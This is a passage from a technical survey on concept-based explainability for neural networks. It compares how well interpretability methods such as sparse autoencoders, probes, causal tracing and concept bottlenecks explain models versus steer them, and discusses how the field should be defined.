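If an explanation correctly identifies the concept behind a model's answer, changing that concept should change the answer. Many researchers therefore expect explanation and control to succeed or fail together. Barez and colleagues write that studying a network's internal mechanisms can give a richer understanding of the network and more reliable control over it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) go further by treating intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal values, as a basic goal of interpretability. They judge an explanation by whether acting on it has the expected effect.

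Others think the two goals need different methods and measures. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a model stores a fact did not help them choose where to edit the model to change that fact. They concluded that understanding a model better may not always show how best to change its behaviour. An explanation has to identify what the model normally relies on, whereas someone who only wants control can use any part of the model that changes the output.

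### Measuring an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's output on new inputs. Colin and colleagues ran such tests with people in 2022, and the husky and wolf experiment with CRAFT used the same approach. ConSim (2025) replaces the person with a language model, which makes it easier to compare many methods. However, a language model can take in far more concepts at once than a person, so an explanation that helps the language model may still overwhelm a human reader.

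Other studies ask people to rate explanations. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people the decisions of a simulated AI system that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. The system explained each decision with a concept, shown as similar snippets from other pictures. Some concepts matched the scene precisely. Others varied what the people in the snippets were doing but kept their position relative to the tracks, which matters more for safety. Müller expected participants to rate the varied concepts as highly as the precise ones, because they suggest that the system has learned to recognize the danger in general.

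Participants rated more general concepts lower than precise ones and about the same as concepts that consistently showed the wrong action, so people may mistake a useful generalisation for an error. They did notice when a concept got the position relative to the tracks wrong. The study used no real model, so the ratings measure how good an explanation looks, not whether it is true.

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tests whether explanations from post-hoc concept bottleneck models match what is visible in bird photographs. A concept's importance for one photograph is its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. The *concept existence metric* is the share of the most important concepts that annotators marked as present in the photograph. If annotators marked three of the top five, the metric is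 0.6. A second metric is the cosine similarity between a concept's weights across all classes and the annotators' values for that concept in those classes. A third measures whether the concept's heat map highlights the right part of the bird.

In many cases, even the most important concepts were absent from the photograph. When they were present, the heat maps often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part. These models do calculate their answers from the scores and weights, so the explanations are still true as descriptions of the computation, but a score called "hooked beak" may not measure hooked beaks. The existence metric can also penalise sound reasoning, since the absence of a red breast may be good evidence for a species.

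A method can do well on one measure of explanation and badly on another. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) alters regions of a retinal image, records how the concept scores respond and fits a simpler model to those responses. It reports attribution accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, stability and consistency. Concepts from a medical segmentation model marked the right region more accurately, and the simpler model reproduced their responses best, explaining about 85% of the variance. Concepts from a vision-language model were more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some image faults.

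### Measuring control

To measure control, researchers look at how strongly the target concept appears, what else has changed and whether the text is still good. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for language models, have a language model rate each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts. The concept score C rates how well the answer includes the concept, the instruction score I how well it responds to the request, and the fluency score F how well it reads. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

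3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that talks only about the target concept and ignores the question gets 0. An answer with no 0s gets at least 1, so an average of 0.1 means that at most one answer in ten scored above 0 on all three counts.

Text quality is hard to measure automatically. Bhalla and colleagues tried perplexity, which is low when another language model can easily predict the text. This was misleading because text that repeats one word also has low perplexity. They relied instead on a language model's ratings of coherence, whose correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model had produced the text.

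Human tests of control are rare. Labarta and colleagues describe one in which 190 people rated the emotion in steered text. Steering made the intended emotions stronger, but above a certain steering strength the text became harder to understand. Labarta and colleagues point out that the study tested whether people could perceive the effect, not whether it helped them do anything.

For edits to facts, Hase and colleagues measure the intended change and the side effects separately. Suppose an engineer edits a model to place Paris in Italy. If p is the probability of "Italy" before the edit and p* the probability afterwards, the *rewrite score* is

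(p* − p) / (1 − p).

A rise from 0.10 to 0.91 gives 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. The *neighbourhood score* uses the probability of "Italy" for a similar subject, such as Marseille, which should not change:

1 − |p* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|).

If that probability rises from 0.10 to 0.28, the score is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.8. A third score measures whether the edit also works when someone rephrases the prompt.

### Detecting and steering the same concepts

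AxBench tests the same methods on detecting concepts and on steering with them, which allows a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues used the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. A language model wrote training texts for every concept, and the supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it.

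The detection test included difficult cases, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method had to bring the concept into answers to ten ordinary requests. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the requests to choose the best one for each concept, and reported the score on the other five.

The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2.

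| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training only a small number of added parameters. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to learn one vector for both tasks.

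Across the nine methods that Wu and colleagues tested on both detecting concepts and steering a model, the rank correlation between average scores on the two tasks was only about 0.33. Linear probes were among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Difference-in-means detected concepts as well as linear probes did, but steered more than twice as well.

The two SAE rows are an even closer comparison, because they differ only in how the feature was chosen. Choosing the feature that best separated the labelled texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

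However, detection is a weak test of explanation. A classifier that only counted the words in each text scored 0.914 without using the model's internals. A probe can also find a concept that the model does not use. Someone who expects explanation and control to succeed together could therefore reply that the probes never correctly explained the model.

Prompting was the best method of control, although it does not explain the model's internal values. Its average steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Newer models follow instructions much better than Gemma 2, so prompting probably has an even larger advantage on them. The benchmark only tests adding concepts, though, and an engineer cannot remove information about gender from a classifier just by prompting it. Wu and colleagues also note that users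 can get around prompts with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's restrictions.

### Do clearer features steer better?

SAEs offer another way to compare the two goals, because a feature can have a clear meaning whether or not it steers well. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once). They measured interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions of the features predicted which texts activate them, and they measured steering with AxBench's scores.

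The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well it steered was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with the more interpretable features also steered better, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features, and −0.22 among those with about 520. The negative value could easily be due to chance, because each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs.

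Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well without considering their meaning. Their measure starts from the probabilities p that a model gives to its k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p.

They calculated C before and after amplifying each feature and kept the features that changed C the most. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and roughly doubled it on the other two models. They evaluated several groups of features for each SAE and reported the best, which may exaggerate the gain. Still, a feature's effect on the output was useful for choosing which features to steer with, and measuring that effect required no description of the feature.

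Interpretability did not predict how much an SAE gained from this selection (the correlation was −0.07, with a confidence interval that included 0). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability matters even less for the best steering features. But they measured the gain as a percentage of each SAE's original score, and this percentage tends to be larger when the original score is low. The result therefore does not show that interpretability is unrelated to the final steering score.

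Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present the strongest challenge to AxBench's conclusion about SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that many of the published feature descriptions, which language models had written, were wrong. Wu and colleagues had also warned that poor descriptions could explain part of the result. Instead of these descriptions, Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".

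They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a given feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then compared these predictions with the real tags. The best-matching features were active on most posts with a tag and on few without it. They also filtered out features with little effect on the output and kept the top 50 feature-tag pairs.

On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums scored roughly 0.6 for steering, about the same as LoRA had in AxBench, where SAEs had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on that model. When Jørgensen and Hansen did not filter features by their effect on the output, performance fell only modestly, so features chosen only for detecting a topic could also make the model produce it. This supports the view that a correct explanation helps with control, and it qualifies AxBench's finding that better detection did not improve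 steering.

The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA scores came from AxBench's original concepts. The forum topics were simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate strength for each feature as another improvement on AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe tuning the strength for each concept.

Prompting remained ahead overall, but steering had nearly caught up on the concept score. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from steered answers being less fluent or less responsive to the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and see SAEs as more useful for research than for products.

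### Intervention as a test of explanations

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs and linear probes with two methods that explain activations in terms of the model's vocabulary. The *logit lens* multiplies a middle layer's activations by the matrix the model uses at the end to score next tokens. Each concept is a token, such as "coffee", and its score shows how strongly the activations already point to that token. The *tuned lens* adds a correction learned for that layer.

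To intervene, they raised the chosen token's score above all the others and used an approximate inverse of the matrix to turn the scores back into activations. They tested ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on four language models with 210 open-ended prompts. An intervention succeeded if the word appeared in the next 30 tokens. They compared the methods by the size of the change to the activations, because the methods use different scales.

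The probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy on both training and test data, yet producing a topic with them required much larger changes than with the lenses. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the training sentences. SAEs also required large changes, partly because some labels were inaccurate. One feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to beans, so amplifying it did not always produce text about coffee.

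The logit lens and tuned lens reached success rates of about 50% and 60% while keeping the text's coherence close to normal, but prompting did better than either. The test suited the lenses because their concepts are words and success meant producing a particular word. The lenses could not be used for a concept such as "write in French", which has no single token. No method that changed activations worked consistently across models on that concept or on two other complex ones, religious and gendered language.

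Successful control does not prove that an explanation is right. The lenses changed the activations in directions nearly at right angles to those used by SAEs and probes, even when all the methods produced the intended topic. At least two quite different directions can therefore make the model produce text about coffee, and success alone cannot show which one the model normally uses. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the lenses capture the text the model is about to produce, while the other methods capture more of the text it has already processed.

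Being able to steer a model seems to change how people judge its explanations. Before steering, two of the eight participants in the study by Labarta and colleagues expressed strong trust because the explanations looked plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. All participants saw the explanations before they steered, so growing familiarity with the tool may account for part of this shift.

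### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues asked whether a more rigorous kind of explanation would show where to intervene. They used *causal tracing*, which changes a model's activations to find out where they carry a fact. For example, GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and leaves the rest of the run noisy. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.6, the tracing effect is

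(0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.65.

If restoring the activations at certain layers has a large effect, those activations carry much of the information about the fact, so an engineer might expect the weights at those layers to be the best ones to edit.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at nine layers with ROME, a method that changes one layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, which ROME's inventors had selected partly through causal tracing, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

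The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues also tried three more editing methods and four more tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task closely resembled tracing, with the model having to give the right answer from a noisy input. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer for each fact.

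Causal tracing finds the layers that carry a fact now, but editing requires a layer where a new fact would take effect, which may be a different one. The likely reason is that the model builds up a fact over several layers, and a change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do.

This is stronger evidence against a close link between explanation and control than AxBench's result for probes, because causal tracing already tests what affects the output. It does not show that the explanation was wrong or that understanding never helps. Tracing helped earlier researchers identify which type of layer to edit and at which word. The experiments concern simple facts in GPT-J and an older, smaller model, GPT-2 XL, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently.

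### Which combinations occur

Methods often control a model effectively without explaining it. Prompting and fine-tuning work without identifying any internal concept, and ROME can change a fact at a layer that does not appear to store it. People can also control a model while misunderstanding what they are doing. Only one of the eight participants in the study by Labarta and colleagues understood that the tool multiplied a feature's score. Several thought it adjusted the model's weights, yet all of them corrected both errors.

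Good explanation with weak control is harder to demonstrate, because many apparent examples show only good detection. Causal tracing is the best candidate. It correctly identifies activations that affect the answer, but barely helps in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact. SAE features that are accurately described but have little steering effect may be another, if the model uses them for something other than producing the topic they respond to. A feature that detects French text could help a model process French input without making it write in French.

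Both goals can succeed together when people design or select for both. In the bottleneck model for knee X-rays, each concept score helped to explain the grade, and correcting two scores improved the predicted grade. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen matched with forum tags also detected topics and produced them. ReFT-r1 trains a single vector, w, both to detect a concept and to produce it. For the activation zᵢ at each token i of a text, it calculates a detection score, max(0, zᵢ · w). It then steers by multiplying w by the average of the k highest scores and adding the result to every activation. Training adjusts w so that this change makes the desired text more likely, while a penalty reduces the scores of tokens outside the top k.

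ReFT-r1 matched a linear probe at detecting concepts, and its steering score was more than five times as high. But it needs labelled examples for every concept, and on the larger Gemma model its steering score was less than half that of prompting.

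## Which methods the definition includes

Some methods only explain a model or only control it, so a definition that names both goals has to make clear whether a method needs one or both. It also has to make clear whether a method must represent, extract and manipulate concepts, or do only some of these. Researchers who have surveyed the field disagree about which methods belong to it.

### Published definitions

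Schwalbe gives the most formal definition, in which concept analysis is any activity that tries to associate natural-language concepts with vectors or subspaces in one chosen latent space. A "concept model" makes the association by predicting something about the concept from an input's activations. This model must be simple, such as a linear classifier, and global, meaning the same model applies to every input. The goals are to find out whether, how well and in what form the latent space holds information about the concept. The definition does not involve the network's output, so a probe that detects "beak" meets it even if the network never uses beaks.

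The definition excludes heat maps, which are neither global nor about the latent space. It also excludes *disentanglement* methods, which train a network so that separate units encode independent factors of variation in the data. Schwalbe points out that these factors need not match anything people recognise, and that the concepts people use are often not independent. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, treat disentanglement as more closely related to concept-based methods. They trace concept identification in computer vision back to disentangled latent spaces, where researchers had noticed that pictures of red cars lay close together.

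Poeta and colleagues require a concept-based method to produce an explanation. In their pipeline, the network maps the input into its latent space, where the method "extracts or directly represents" a set of concepts, and the result is an explanation. This wording includes both post-hoc methods and by-design models. Their survey excludes papers that use the word "concept" but don't use concepts in an explainability framework. They define explanation broadly, though. A method qualifies if it names the concept that one neuron responds to, even if it doesn't link that concept to the model's output.

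*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a stricter account, in which all concept-based explainability methods extract concepts and then score how much each one contributes to the model's decision. This fits TCAV, ACE and CRAFT but not Network Dissection, which matches filters with concepts but doesn't score their contributions.

Lee and colleagues, who include Schwalbe, accept more forms of representation than the 2022 definition does, among them clusters and curved regions. They also come closest to combining the three operations with the two goals, since they cover representations that researchers extract after training or enforce during it, and ways of changing those representations to control the model. But they present control as something that concept-based explanations make possible, and don't require it. Gupta and Narayanan likewise treat improving the model as a further aim, which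 they divide into making it more interpretable and making it generalise better.

### The border with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour through its internal computation. Barez and colleagues require such work to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. They place concept-based methods in a "middle ground" because these methods examine the internals but usually establish only correlations. They become mechanistic once a researcher steers the model along a concept's direction or removes the components associated with that concept.

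*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides methods by their starting point instead. In *reverse engineering*, the researcher starts from the network, splits it into components and works out what each one does. In *concept-based interpretability*, the researcher starts from a concept and looks for components that correspond to it. The paper counts both as mechanistic interpretability, so a probe qualifies even without an intervention. It still recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal tests then have to confirm.

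The two starting points are worth separating because a network may solve a problem in a way that nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. People might solve it by carrying, but the network used Fourier transforms, as researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe for "carry" would have missed this method.

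However, the division excludes too much to serve as a definition of concept-based work. Sparse autoencoders start from the network, so Sharkey and colleagues treat them as reverse engineering. The same reasoning would put ACE and CRAFT in that category, although nearly everyone else regards them as concept-based. A few methods also belong partly to both categories. For example, Sharkey and colleagues describe one that searches for a direction separating true statements from false ones without being told which are which, but someone still has to write pairs of opposed statements for it.

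Barez and colleagues classify probes as concept-based and sparse autoencoders as mechanistic, but an autoencoder by itself only re-expresses activations as features. Until someone intervenes on those features, it provides no more causal evidence than a probe does, and Barez and colleagues also warn that many of the features may play no causal role. Amnesic probing uses a probe and then intervenes on the model, so it meets the conditions for both categories.

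It seems better to let the categories "concept-based" and "mechanistic" overlap. "Concept-based" describes the terms in which a researcher explains or controls a model, and "mechanistic" describes the evidence about its computation, so a method can be either, both or neither.

### If one operation is enough

On a loose reading of the definition, a method needs only one of the three operations. Extracting or manipulating a concept requires representing it, so the only requirement is that the method represents concepts.

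Without the goal of explaining or controlling a model, the definition would include far too many methods, such as word embeddings. Word embeddings are lists of numbers, one list per word, that software learned from text long before today's language models. Words with similar uses get similar lists. Schwalbe recalls the best-known result, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". In a made-up version with two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, −1). The result is (1, −1), which represents a royal woman. The embedding represents the concept of gender as a direction, and the arithmetic looks like manipulation of that concept.

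The definition also includes an ordinary classifier, because its final layer has units for concepts people understand, such as "parrot". Schwalbe notes this and says the main interest is in concepts missing from the network's output, such as body parts in a network that detects pedestrians.

The definition excludes a table of word vectors and an output unit because neither explains a model or changes what it does. Work that uses the vectors may still qualify. For example, if a hiring model takes word embeddings as input, using their gender direction to explain the model's rankings would be concept-based, and so would removing that direction to change the rankings.

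The method also has to explain or control the model through the represented concept. Otherwise the definition would include a parrot classifier with a heat map, because the classifier represents "parrot" and the heat map explains its answer, though only in terms of pixels.

### If all three are necessary

The strict reading, which requires a method to manipulate concepts, excludes the field's best-known methods. TCAV, for example, extracts a concept vector and computes a gradient along it, but never runs the network on altered activations. The gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change, so computing it does not count as manipulating the concept.

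Concept bottleneck models fail for another reason: they let users correct concepts, but they have no extraction step.

Few people who work with concept-based methods would accept a definition that excludes TCAV and concept bottleneck models. A review for pathologists, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), classifies both as concept-based, along with models that align regions of an image with diagnostic terms. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses concept vectors, bottlenecks and activation steering together as ways to explain language models with concepts. However, it defines the method much more narrowly, as mapping the input to concepts and then using a linear classifier to predict the answer from them, which only bottlenecks and their relatives do.

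A narrower definition would also exclude most concept discovery methods. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) criticises most of this work for not evaluating interventions on the discovered concepts. But the criticism is about how well researchers have tested their concepts, and the paper still describes the work as concept discovery.

The table lists ten methods. "Partly" means the method describes what the network represents but doesn't explain why the network gave its output. "Optional" means researchers can use the method this way but often don't.

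| Method | Represent | Extract | Manipulate | Explain | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | – |
| TCAV | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| ACE | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| CRAFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sparse autoencoder with named features | Yes | Yes | Optional | Partly | Optional |
| Concept bottleneck model | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amnesic probing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
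| Interchange interventions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| LEACE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Steering with difference-in-means | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Only the first column has a "Yes" in every row. The same pattern appears when Kůr and colleagues write bottlenecks, TCAV and ICE in a single notation. The common element is a function that reads a concept from the activations. In a bottleneck, the function picks out one unit. In TCAV, it computes w · z + β and returns 1 if the result is positive. In ICE, it returns a map of scores over the image. Their general definition of a concept extractor doesn't require changing a score.

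In actual usage, therefore, a method is concept-based if it represents concepts that people can understand and uses those representations to explain or control a model. It does not also have to extract or manipulate the concepts, but whether it does determines what kind of concept-based method it is.

A method should need to serve only one goal, explanation or control, to count as concept-based, since only the bottleneck has an unqualified "Yes" for both. This would include steering that nobody uses to explain anything, which fits poorly in a field with "explainable" in its name. The definition by Poeta and colleagues would exclude it. A reasonable compromise is to call such steering concept-based and keep the term C-XAI for work that explains.

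The goals also exclude some research with "concept" in its title. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* includes the Large Concept Model, which writes text by predicting the next sentence in a space of "concepts". The model counts as concept-based only if somebody uses that space to explain or control it in terms people understand.

### Heat maps, probes and prompts

The definition excludes a heat map over pixels on its own, because a pixel isn't a concept, but a concept-based method can still use heat maps. *Concept Relevance Propagation*, which Schnake and colleagues describe, traces a prediction back through one internal unit at a time. Researchers first work out what the unit represents from the inputs that activate it most, so each heat map corresponds to a concept.

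A bare probe is harder to classify. It represents and extracts a concept, and Schwalbe, Barez and colleagues, and Sharkey and colleagues all include probes. But it would fail the criterion in *Sparks of Explainability* because it doesn't assign importance to concepts. If an explanation has to show why a model gave its answer, neither a probe nor Network Dissection provides one, yet it would be odd to exclude Network Dissection, one of the methods that started the field. A probe used to learn what the network represents therefore belongs beside it in the table, with "Partly" under "Explain".

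Using a probe only to warn of a hidden behaviour is monitoring. This may be very useful, but it doesn't explain the behaviour or change the concept behind it, so it serves neither of the two goals.

Prompting is not a concept-based method, although telling a language model to "write formally" uses a concept to control it. The person writing the prompt hasn't linked "formal" to anything inside the model and has no concept score to raise or lower. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe a prompt prefix of this kind as a perturbation of the model's representations, one that probably has a large effect on some prompts and almost none on others. But every change to the input changes the activations, so if that were enough, correcting a typing error would count too.

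*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction by defining steering as control without prompts. Its model learns a vector for each concept during training and uses it to make predictions, so researchers can steer with that vector without extracting it afterwards. In such a model, "formal" could have a definite location and an adjustable strength. A prompt can still be part of a concept-based method if researchers extract a vector from the activations it produces, as Davarmanesh and colleagues did for fears and personas.

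### Directions without names, and words without directions

Lee and colleagues describe a concept representation as having a part for people, usually a set of examples or a piece of text, and a part in the latent space. Sparse autoencoders at first supply only the latent part. In the software by Poché and colleagues, interpreting the learned dimensions is a separate step after training. Lee and colleagues say that a discovery method establishes a concept only once someone has labelled what the method found.

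Barez and colleagues instead define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. This definition suits their subject, since a dangerous model could rely on something nobody has a word for, but it suits concept-based explanation less well. A user who reads that "feature 20,417 raised the score" learns no more than one who is given a neuron's number.

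So an unnamed direction is a candidate for a concept. It counts as one if someone can tell which inputs have the property it represents, even if people can't agree on a name for it, as happened with ACE's clusters. Engineers may get the behaviour they want by steering with a direction that fails this test, but they are then searching for useful directions rather than acting on concepts.

Written descriptions supply the human part of a concept representation, and whether they qualify depends on what they describe. Feldhus and Kopf cover descriptions that language models write for neurons, attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) and autoencoder features. A description such as "legal clauses" completes a concept representation when it is attached to a feature and tested against the feature's activations. Most such tests examine only when the feature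 is active. Feldhus and Kopf also list tests that steer the feature and check whether the output changes as the description suggests. These tests bring the description closer to a full explanation.

Methods that describe attention heads fit the definition less neatly. One method infers from a head's weights that the head maps countries to their capitals. This mapping is an operation the model performs, whereas a concept is a property of an input, such as "is a country".

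The definition excludes a model's own account of its answer. If a chatbot writes that it chose "parrot" because of the hooked beak, its explanation uses concepts, but nothing connects the words with its activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that such explanations are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. Barez and colleagues classify circuit analysis as mechanistic. Sharkey and colleagues find a concept-based step in it, which they consider a weakness, because researchers begin by choosing a task and a data set based on their own idea of the task. A circuit can match the network well on average over the data set but badly on individual examples, which suggests that the network may not divide its work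 into the tasks people have in mind.

Most circuit analysis is mechanistic but not concept-based, because the task that someone chose to study is not itself a concept represented in the model. The components of most circuits are attention heads and whole layers, and the analysis describes the steps they carry out, such as one head finding a repeated name and another suppressing it.

Circuit analysis is also concept-based when the circuit's components are features with meanings. Feldhus and Kopf describe circuits built from autoencoder features, which researchers have used to investigate gender bias in a classifier. These circuits describe the model's steps in terms of concepts, and researchers can test a feature's role by switching it off.

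### Dictionaries defined on the input

DictXAI, which Schnake and colleagues published in October 2026, never looks at the model's activations. It starts with a dictionary of patterns called atoms, each with the same format as an input. For images, these might be small striped patches with a set angle, size and position. For heart recordings they are waveforms, and for mass spectrometry they are the measured profiles of single microbes. The method describes an input x as a weighted sum of a few atoms dⱼ by choosing weights αⱼ that minimise

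½‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|.

For a two-pixel picture x = (3, 2), a single atom d = (1, 1) and λ = 1, the best weight is 2, which gives (2, 2) and leaves a remainder of (1, 0). If the model computes f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, its output is 4 for the real picture and 2 for the rebuilt one. Schnake and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by keeping the remainder as an extra atom, so the sum is exactly x and the output is still 4. Removing the first atom leaves (1, 0), for which the output is 2, so that atom contributed 4 − 2 = 2.

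Most published definitions exclude this method. Poeta et al. and Schwalbe both locate concepts in the network's latent space, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) explicitly covers only concepts in the representation space, not those in the input space.

The case for including it is stronger than these definitions suggest. Because the sum reproduces x exactly, the weights and the remainder act like a new first layer in front of the model. One function turns the input into weights and a remainder, and another adds them up and runs the original network. Latent-space methods use the same split into h and g. Each atom has a score, and changing the score changes what the model computes. Schnake and colleagues use this both to explain predictions and, by removing the atoms responsible, to stop a model from relying on a misleading pattern. The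 pattern then can't return by another route inside the network, which is a common problem when erasing concepts from activations.

DictXAI therefore represents and manipulates concepts and serves both goals, but it doesn't extract concepts, because its atoms come from the dictionary rather than the trained model. Its row in the table is the same as a bottleneck's, and it can't show which concepts the network has learned. The atoms also have to mean something to the user, which can increase the error. On handwritten digits, a dictionary of 800 atoms learned from the data had a mean squared error of 0.017, while one with about 10,000 striped patches, whose angles and sizes are easy to read, had an error of 0.032.

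CaCE also works on the input, but it doesn't pass the same test. It edits the photograph itself, and nothing the model computes with ever stands for "beak". Gupta and Narayanan still list it among concept-based methods, and it would qualify under the broader criterion of Bjøru and colleagues, who call an explanation concept-based if its vocabulary is concepts instead of data features. The definition here is narrower than usage because, under their criterion, a concept-based method would no longer have to represent concepts.
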